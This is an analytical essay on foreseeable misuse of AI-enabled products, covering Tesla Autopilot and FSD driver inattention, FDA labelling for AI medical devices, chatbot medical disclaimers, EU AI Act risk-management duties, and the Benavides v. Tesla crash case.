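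A measure of compliance can also mislead. Autopilot's alerts were meant to make drivers pay attention, but in the field study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers learned to satisfy the steering-wheel sensor. In that study, 98% of alerts ended at the silent first stage, which shows a high rate of compliance but not that drivers were paying attention.

The effect of even thorough instruction can fade. In the Volvo study, the two groups whose training emphasised the system's limits were more than three times as distracted while using it in the second half of the month as in the first, although only one group's increase was statistically significant. A reminder would help if the drivers had forgotten the training, but they may instead have stopped believing it.

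### Limits that are hard to put into words

Because a learned component's limits are statistical, it often has no clear line between safe and unsafe use comparable to a kitchen scale's 5 kg maximum.

Suppose people use the mole app on 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. The app misses 2 of the melanomas and correctly calls 784 of the harmless moles "low risk". The maker could truthfully write either that the app misses one melanoma in ten or that only one "low risk" result in 393 is wrong. The second figure sounds far more reassuring, and printing it alone would encourage overtrust, so the label should include both. It should also give the higher miss rate for badly lit photographs, because an average hides it.

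An update can make a previously correct warning harmful. After the fracture software's update, for example, an old label advising extra care with wrists would draw radiologists' attention away from ribs, where errors had increased.

Makers can't warn about limits they haven't found, such as the wolf alarm's failure on bare grass, but they can describe the data they used. A farmer who reads that nearly all the wolf photographs came from snowy places might think to test the alarm in summer. That is a lot to expect of a farmer when the developers missed the problem, but the description is easy to provide and may help an expert buyer.

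### A manual, an alert or a statement of uncertainty

The timing of information largely determines what it is good for.

| Type of information | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Stable limits, such as "adults only" | People may not read it, or may forget it |
| Alert during use | Something the user must do now | The product must detect the problem early enough |
| Statement of uncertainty on each output | Outputs that differ in reliability | The product may give a wrong answer with high confidence |

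An alert can miss the same problems as the system it protects, as when Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) failed to warn drivers in time that its cameras were impaired. In the manual, Tesla can warn that cameras may not work in low sun without relying on the car to detect the problem.

Statements of uncertainty can show users which answers are most worth checking. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and checking an answer always reveals any error. A user who checks 500 answers at random catches about 25 errors. If the chatbot marks 100 answers as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones, a user who checks only those 100 catches 30 errors with a fifth of the effort.

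But if only 20 of the wrong answers are marked, the same user catches 20, fewer than by checking at random. The marks reduce uncaught errors only if they cover a larger share of the errors than the user would have caught without them. A notice on every answer avoids this problem but doesn't help the user choose which answers to check.

### Labels for AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed detailed labels for medical devices that contain AI, but hasn't finalised them. The proposal is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft published in January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation", and its recommendations are nonbinding. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second priority. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*,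 that the agency had moved it to the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

According to the law firm King & Spalding, the draft label should include a statement that the device uses AI; the model's inputs, outputs and architecture; the data behind it; its measured performance; how the maker will monitor that performance; and "all known limitations". Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that makers should also address the risks of interpreting the software's outputs. The agency recommends putting the key points on a "model card", a short summary for users, and provides an example.

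McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* infers that one of the agency's main concerns is that users won't understand a device's limitations. If so, the length of the list is a drawback. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a result about a rib doesn't need to know the model's architecture, and ISO/IEC's advice on unnecessary information applies too. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions may be a better guide because, according to Greenberg Traurig, it appears to favour the information most relevant to the decision over more detailed labelling.

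Makers could use a usability evaluation, the subject of an appendix to the draft, to check whether people understand a model card. For the mole app, they might ask representative users whether a "low risk" result means they can cancel an examination their doctor has requested. If 59 out of 59 answer correctly, the maker can be 95% confident that more than 95% of such users understand this point. The test wouldn't show how many of them would attend the examination.

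The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a device, so that the maker doesn't have to submit each one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that such a plan includes labelling or certain notification requirements. For the fracture software, a useful notice would state both that average accuracy had risen and that errors on ribs had become more common.

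Guidance on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Draft guidance is among its priorities for fiscal 2027. The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for instructions.

### Chatbot disclaimers

Many people ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions, though the developers did not design these chatbots as medical devices. The closest thing to a product label is often a disclaimer in the chatbot's answer.

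Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that medical disclaimers had become rare. They submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

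The average rate of disclaimers in answers to written questions fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure is less reliable than the trend because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a wrong dose could be fatal.

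Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models included almost none, so the average across all four is about 10%. The rate for images therefore seems to have halved, while the rate for questions fell almost to zero.

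The results also depend on how a disclaimer is defined. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor. That advice may be more useful than a statement that the model is not a doctor, because it tells users what to do, whereas most already know that the model is not a doctor. A model that replaced "I am an AI" with "go to an emergency department now" would have scored worse in the study, even though the new warning is better.

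Sharma and colleagues recommend a mandatory disclaimer on every medical output, adapted to the seriousness of the case. They measured how often disclaimers appear, not how users respond to them, so their study doesn't show that the disclaimers would make people safer. Adapting the wording seems sensible, but users would soon get used to seeing a disclaimer on every output and could learn to skip it.

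People who get used to seeing disclaimers on doubtful answers might also put too much trust in answers without them, much as clinicians in the study of selective prediction may have taken a withheld prediction as reassurance. A disclaimer on every answer could instead lead people to reject correct advice more often, which was already the more common error in the experiment with West Point cadets and the public.

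To test whether disclaimers reduce overtrust, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same answers with no disclaimer, a fixed disclaimer, or a disclaimer only on doubtful answers. They would need to count both the wrong answers people follow and the correct answers people reject, because otherwise a disclaimer that made people distrust everything would look like a success.

### Names that contradict the manual

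A product's name reaches nearly every user, including those who never open the manual. ISO/IEC recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because people may take "safety" as an assurance that there is no risk. By the same reasoning, "Full Self-Driving" is a poor name for a system that requires the driver to watch the road.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising over this name and "Autopilot". It also objected to a sentence in Tesla's marketing that described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla initially argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech.

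An administrative judge ruled against Tesla in November 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the agency accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension applied. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

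Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided suspension, the California DMV confirmed on 17 February (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling on 13 February. According to EVMagz, it argued that the DMV had failed to prove that consumers were misled into believing the cars could drive unsupervised.

Tesla's argument raises a fair question about cause and effect, since the ruling doesn't show how many drivers looked away because of a name. Some of the evidence is anecdotal. In TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'*, for example, a driver stopped for speeding told police, "I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on". In the Volvo study, the group whose training emphasised the system's benefits was from the start the most distracted when using it, but this is only a hint, because the group also differed from the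 others in ways besides training.

The sentence about "no action required" is harder to defend because it directly contradicts the need for supervision. It also blurs the line between use and misuse, because promotional material helps define the intended use in the 2021 European scheme. A driver who believed the sentence and stopped watching could therefore claim to be using the car as intended.

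It is difficult to show who saw a particular claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order allowing Tesla customers in California to bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the reason was a lack of proof that all the customers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website.

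### A driver who does not want to look

Statements by a company's chief executive can also undermine its warnings. In December 2025, someone asked Elon Musk on X whether drivers could text while using the latest version of FSD. According to Fortune (2025), he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Safety experts cited in the article said that texting while using FSD was illegal.

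In September 2026, Musk shared a video of Larry, a 98-year-old from New Mexico who uses FSD in a new Tesla Model Y. *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Larry as saying, "I don't want to look, it's just doing it", while the car handles an intersection. Musk added a heart emoji, and the clip passed 9 million views.

Tesla says that FSD requires "active driver supervision" and doesn't make the car autonomous, so Larry's behaviour is indirect misuse. A clearer disclaimer might not change it, because he seems to understand that the car could fail. He says that it hasn't made mistakes and that he is taking a chance with good odds. His own experience has persuaded him that the risk is small, and Musk's approval may persuade other drivers too.

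Tesla also advertises FSD as a way for older people to stay independent. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) describes a 93-year-old who can now run errands and visit her son 400 miles away. The requirement to remain attentive and ready to take over is in a footnote to this appealing story, so it is hardly the conspicuous warning that ISO/IEC ask for.

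Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes injury lawyer Brian White, who argues that the people who would benefit most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. Someone with slow reactions or poor eyesight would be a weak backup for the software. The article also cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be responsible for crashes involving right turns.

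These facts don't settle whether FSD makes older drivers less safe. An 85-year-old who would drive anyway might be safer with the system than without it, even when supervising it badly. The concern is greater for people who would otherwise have stopped driving, because the system puts them on the road in a supervising role they may be unable to perform. Tesla's story seems closer to the second case, since it describes the woman as "now able to drive herself to appointments".

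A design team can check for this problem before an advertisement appears by asking what a viewer who believed it would do. If that behavior is already on the team's list of misuse scenarios, the company should change the advertisement or assume in its risk calculations that the misuse will become more common.

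## European rules that require makers to anticipate misuse

The European Union (EU) requires the makers of several kinds of product to plan for foreseeable misuse. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets the most detailed duties, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these systems do sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an independent assessment under EU safety law, as fracture-detection software usually would. Under the Act, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses it in its work is a "deployer".

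Cars are largely outside these duties, because vehicle approval law covers them, including the UN rules for Level 2 systems.

### The definition in Article 3(13)

Under the AI Act, misuse is using a system in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, this misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it can arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other systems, whether or not those use AI.

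Guide 51 refers to "readily predictable" behaviour, which sounds narrower than "foreseeable" behaviour. The difference is probably small, because the older phrase reappears in the Act's preamble, though one could argue that behaviour a provider foresees only after a month of watching users is foreseeable without being readily predictable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 65*, providers should cover uses outside the intended purpose that can reasonably be expected from "readily predictable human behaviour". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

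The AI Act's reference to other systems is new. Suppose a hospital connects its image archive to fracture software made for adults, and the archive forwards every wrist X-ray, including children's, without anyone deciding to submit a child's. An AI agent clearing a backlog for the hospital could also send the software children's X-rays. Under Guide 51, an engineer would have to trace this misuse to the predictable behaviour of whoever connected the two systems, but under the AI Act the interaction between the systems is enough. A team that looks for misuse scenarios therefore has to list the software as well as the people around the product.

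The Act also covers more kinds of harm than Guide 51, because providers must consider fundamental rights as well. For example, an employer who misuses software for ranking applicants may discriminate against hundreds of people without injuring anyone.

### The steps of Article 9

Article 9 obliges providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Paragraph 2, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, has four steps:

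- **(a)** Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system for its intended purpose.
- **(b)** Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- **(c)** Evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
- **(d)** Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures to address the risks identified under point (a).

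The measures follow nearly the same order of priority as in Guide 51. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on controls, information or training for deployers. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the EU sets no numerical threshold for this.

Paragraph 3 limits the exercise to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The medical-device definition of abnormal use similarly depends on what the manufacturer could do about the behaviour.

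The rules on testing give misuse less weight. Providers must test against thresholds suited to the intended purpose. The comparison of drafts on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that the European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add "or reasonably foreseeable misuse" to this requirement, but the final text does not include those words. A provider could therefore meet the testing rule using only adults' X-rays, but would then have little evidence for the evaluation of misuse that point (b) requires.

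### Must providers reduce the risks of misuse?

Under the four steps, providers must evaluate the risks of misuse, but the duty to adopt measures refers only to risks in intended use.

Read literally, this means that the maker of the fracture software could find that it misses many fractures in children's X-rays, record the result, and leave the software unchanged. There are reasonable arguments for this reading. Only the articles are binding, not the recitals. Both the Commission's 2021 draft and Parliament's amendments expressly tied acceptable risk to misuse as well as intended use, but that wording is not in the final text. A company facing a fine could also argue that authorities should not punish it for breaching a duty the article does not clearly impose.

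On the broader reading, providers must also reduce the risks of misuse. The best textual support is in paragraph 5, which calls for design measures against risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", without restricting this to point (a). Recital 65 also supports this reading, since it describes identifying risks and implementing measures in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It adds that measures against foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system, although it encourages providers to consider training where necessary. There would be no point in saying this if providers had no duty to adopt measures against misuse. For the fracture software, the recital suggests that the maker may reject children's files instead of retraining the model on them.

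Under the literal reading, if data from hospitals revealed a dangerous misuse that nobody had foreseen, point (c) would require the provider to evaluate it, but the provider could then ignore it under Article 9. It is hard to see why the EU would require companies to collect such data but let them ignore the dangers it revealed.

The gap may be an accident of drafting. In the Commission's draft, the duty to adopt measures did not refer to any particular step. Parliament moved misuse into point (a) and deleted point (b), but its version of point (d) still mentioned "points a and b". Negotiators may have adopted Parliament's sentence, removed the reference to point (b), and then kept the Commission's separate step for misuse, which would produce the present text. This is only an inference, and someone who favours the literal reading could reply that the negotiators deliberately kept only the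 reference to point (a).

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, takes the broader view that providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. Much of the other scholarship on Article 9 concerns how much risk may remain. Some scholars would compare the cost of each measure with the harm it prevents, while others doubt that the Act allows this.

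The broader reading is more convincing, mainly because of paragraph 5 and the odd result for point (c). But the EU amended the Act in 2026 without closing the gap. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which would be a good place to close it.

### Instructions and human oversight

Even on the literal reading, providers cannot ignore misuse, because two other articles mention it.

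Under Article 13, the instructions must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The maker of the fracture software would have to tell hospitals what can happen if they submit a child's X-ray, not just that the software is for adults.

These instructions are for deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who photographs a mole at home is therefore not a deployer, though a clinic that uses the same app is. The home user should still get a warning, because medical device law has its own rules on information for patients, but Article 13 does not require it.

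Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after other measures. The final text on this point is very close to the Commission's 2021 draft. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies what the deployer should do.

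This narrows the dispute over Article 9, because a provider has to support human oversight against misuse under either reading. The literal reading would remove only the duty to adopt other design measures, such as an automatic check of the patient's age. That would seriously weaken protection against direct misuse, because such a check stops the child's X-ray before anyone has to notice a wrong result.

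Indirect misuse weakens oversight in a different way. A radiologist who signs a report without looking at the image is not providing the oversight that Article 14 relies on. The EU partly recognises this by requiring providers to enable the people in charge of oversight to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since even very experienced radiologists did poorly when given wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. A provider would serve the article's purpose better by asking for the radiologist's own reading first than by adding a paragraph about bias to the manual.

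### Does malicious use count?

Suppose an employer deliberately uses applicant-ranking software to filter out older people. The provider did not intend this, but can easily predict that some employers will try it.

Malicious use can arguably count as reasonably foreseeable misuse under the EU AI Act, since the definition doesn't depend on whether the user acts lawfully or in good faith. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, interprets Article 9 as requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor".

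The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provide stronger support. They ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse". Most people who make such images know they are doing wrong, so "misuse" must include malicious use here. The accompanying recital also counts foreseeable circumvention of the safeguards if it needs no "significant technical modification".

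The opposing argument is that the ban concerns two especially harmful practices and does not settle the meaning of misuse in Article 9. The drafters mentioned circumvention expressly, perhaps because they doubted that the ordinary term covered it. The AI Act also has a separate article on cybersecurity, which covers attacks by outsiders. In product safety, some well-known texts, such as the European scheme of 2021 and ISO 21448, exclude bad faith from misuse and treat it as abuse.

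The first answer seems better, because the EU used the same defined term in both places and the definition doesn't depend on the user's motives. The duty need not be unlimited, since paragraph 3 of Article 9 excludes risks that a provider cannot reasonably reduce. The maker of the ranking software can't know an employer's motives, but it can leave out a filter for age and record how each employer changes the ranking criteria. The criterion of significant technical modification would also be a sensible guide outside the ban, requiring providers to plan for a trick that any user can quickly copy but not for someone who rebuilds the system.

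### Can a narrow purpose shrink the duty?

The provider defines the intended purpose, so it partly decides what counts as misuse. If the maker of the fracture software adds "adults only" to the manual, using the software on a child's X-ray changes from intended use to misuse.

This changes little on the broader reading of Article 9, because the provider can foresee the misuse and must still reduce the risk. On the literal reading, the same two words would remove the duty to adopt measures for children. That would reward providers for writing the narrowest purpose they can, which is another reason to doubt the literal reading.

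A provider also can't limit a product's intended purpose in the manual while advertising it for wider uses, because the intended purpose includes uses described in the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a provider claims in a brochure that its software "works for every patient", it will find it hard to argue that use on children is misuse. Spoken promises by sales staff can have the same effect, so the provider has to control those as well as its written materials.

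A narrow purpose matters most when it keeps a system out of the high-risk category. Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant and states that customers must not use it to rank job applicants, but an employer does so anyway. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original company must normally help, for example by disclosing known limitations and giving technical access. Under the 2026 text, however, it does not have to help if it "clearly specified" that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

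A one-sentence disclaimer can therefore move most of the responsibility to the employer, who may have neither the data nor the skill to meet it. This is fair when the misuse is rare and the employer knows what it is doing, but less fair when the provider can see that thousands of customers use its product to rank applicants. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the same time as the amendments. The final version could limit the effect of disclaimers that a provider knows its customers ignore.

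In the EU, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, but the EU has added a rule that a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A maker therefore can't avoid the rules by describing a robot's collision detector as a convenience feature.

### Machinery and consumer products

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive. Its definition of misuse is close to the one in Guide 51. Manufacturers must include foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment and account for it in the design, so the regulation doesn't have a gap like the one in Article 9. They must also consider hazards from behaviour that the machine is meant to develop after it goes on sale.

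Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. A maker of sorting robots would then find its main duties in one law, and the Commission could write the rule on misuse more clearly than in the AI Act.

The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, has applied since December 2024 to consumer products, such as kitchen chairs, to the extent that more specific EU safety rules don't cover them. A product is safe if it presents no more than minimal, acceptable risks under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Standing on a chair is a foreseeable condition of use, so assessors have to consider it whether or not it counts as misuse. They also have to consider vulnerable consumers and, where relevant, a product's ability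 to learn and evolve. The regulation is much less detailed than Article 9, but its test is simpler and doesn't depend on how the maker describes the product's purpose.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). One reason was that the technical standards were late.

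| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9, 13 and 14 for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9, 13 and 14 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

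A system already on the market at the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Hospitals could therefore use an older version of the fracture software for years without its maker carrying out the steps in Article 9. Medical device law would still apply to that version.

The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where other EU product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. For some medical devices, manufacturers' existing risk management could then replace parts of Article 9.

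### The draft standard for Article 9

Providers will probably rely on a European standard, EN 18228, to work out what Article 9 means in practice. If the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

EN 18228 is still a draft. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment. Finland's consultation ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), and Germany's from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

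The draft has a clause on identifying foreseeable misuse and repeats the AI Act's definition with two notes. Under the first, human behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users. Under the second, misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", as in the medical standard ISO 14971. The second note covers a hurried radiologist who skips the image on purpose. It doesn't settle whether malicious misuse is covered, since people can break the instructions intentionally and still mean well.

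In the dispute over Article 9, CEN-CENELEC lean towards the broader reading. Their draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk, for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and then control the risks. It does not specify acceptable levels, so two makers of fracture software could follow the same process and reach different conclusions about how many missed fractures in children are tolerable.

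The standard may be published quickly. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations announced that standards for the AI Act can skip the formal vote if the consultation result is positive, and that they would then address the comments in the next version. A flaw in the clause on misuse could therefore remain in the first edition even if a national body had pointed it out.

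Publication would not create the legal presumption by itself. The formal vote on EN 18286, a related quality management standard, ended in June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists the standard as not harmonised. Machine makers can also use the accepted AI Act standards to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, until the EU has standards for such systems under that regulation.

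## Misuse as a defence after an injury

After an injury, a maker's lawyers often argue that somebody misused the product and should bear the blame. This defence is strongest when the misuse was hard to foresee, so it is much weaker when the maker's own records show that the misuse happened repeatedly.

### Misuse in American product liability

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes it in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which courts may follow or reject.

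Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Warnings are inadequate if reasonable warnings could have reduced or avoided those risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

Courts take foreseeable misuse into account when they consider alternative designs, but sellers need not design or warn against misuse that is particularly unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid. Guide 51 has no such limit. In the ALI's example, a college student climbs to the top bar of a chair's back to reach a bookshelf, and the chair tips over. A furniture maker could probably predict that a few students will do this, but the ALI considers it too unreasonable to design against, though the case would be harder to decide if the student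 had stood on the seat.

The ALI also considers warnings no substitute for a reasonably safe design. If a safer design is reasonably practical, the maker must adopt it. The rule and the reasons for it are similar to Guide 51's order of priority, but a maker that ignores this rule may have to pay damages.

Florida's courts use two tests for a design defect. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set them out in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The risk-utility test resembles the Restatement's and requires a reasonable alternative design.

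The consumer-expectation test works less well for unfamiliar technology. According to a machine-written summary on NoticeRegistry (2026), a California appeal court held that the test didn't apply to an accident in which a toddler had misused a Tesla, because ordinary consumers have no experience on which to base expectations about such an event. The claimant had given up the alternative test at trial.

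A maker can cite misuse to argue that the product was not defective, or that the defect did not cause the injury. Either argument defeats the claim if it succeeds. Otherwise, the maker can ask for lower damages under comparative fault, under which the jury divides responsibility among the people and companies involved.

Suppose a driver with $10 million in losses is 67% at fault and the car maker 33%. Some states would award the driver $3.3 million, but most would award nothing because the driver bears most of the fault. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, which makes misuse a powerful defence in these cases. The defence is less powerful when the injured person is a bystander who did not misuse the car.

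### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering function, to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the car let McGee use it on this road.

Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down to find it.

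The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked for them. Autopilot switched off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The car pushed the Tahoe into them, killing her and severely injuring him.

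McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds to react.

Autopilot had locked the driver out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he frequently got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. It had already locked him out once on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have triggered another lockout.

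He testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely and that the car would not stop at stop signs. But he also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. These statements could both be true, since someone can accept responsibility for watching the road and still believe the car will probably catch a mistake.

### Direct and indirect misuse in the crash

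ISO 21448 had no role in the verdict, but its distinction helps to separate McGee's acts.

| Act | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using Autopilot on a road with a junction | Direct | The system was outside its operational design domain and could not handle the stop sign |
| Restarting Autopilot after a lockout | Direct | Autopilot would otherwise have stayed off |
| Pressing the accelerator | Disputed | It either prevented braking or only raised the speed |
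| Reaching for the phone | Indirect | It left nobody to correct the car's failure to stop |

McGee's use of the accelerator is difficult to classify. He pressed it by no more than 20%. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged to some degree, but disagreed about whether the press had disabled automatic emergency braking. If the car would otherwise have braked, the press was direct misuse.

In its post-trial motion, however, Tesla (2025) argued that its 2019 emergency braking was designed to react only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and would not have reacted to the side of a Tahoe parked off the road. On that account, pressing the accelerator was indirect misuse, which raised the speed from 45 to 62 mph and nearly doubled the car's kinetic energy ((62/45)² ≈ 1.9). Tesla's argument also weakens its claim that McGee ignored or overrode every safety feature, because he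 could not have overridden braking that would not have occurred anyway.

Restarting after a lockout comes closest to abuse, since McGee did it deliberately and repeatedly. But he did not use a dummy hand or any other trick. The car allowed the restart, and Tesla had a record of the lockouts.

### The case against Tesla

Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies two main theories of design defect: that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that it did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

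The plaintiffs had good evidence that Tesla could have foreseen the result. After investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions and better detect when drivers are inattentive. Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on approved roads. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements, which would have suspended McGee's access long before his 23rd lockout.

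Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, since every driver knows to watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and that reasonable people could disagree about that given Tesla's claims about the system.

She also drew a distinction much like ISO/IEC's between instructions and warnings. The messages on the display told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions. The manual did mention death, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, an inadequate warning normally can't be the cause of an injury if the user hasn't read it. Bloom still left the issue to the jury because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the electronic manual hard to find.

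She dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim required showing that the particular car departed from its intended design. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in AI software might count, but they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from what Tesla had designed. By this reasoning, a learned component with the same weakness in every car has a design defect. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said.

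### Tesla's best argument

Tesla's strongest argument concerns causation. People drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone at that point in an ordinary car. Restricting Autopilot to highways would not have stopped him from speeding.

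Tesla also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash at that speed. Over 70 models had driver assistance, but only the Cadillac CT6, whose system was hands-free, restricted it to mapped roads. Florida requires juries to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, so that they do not judge a 2019 car by later technology.

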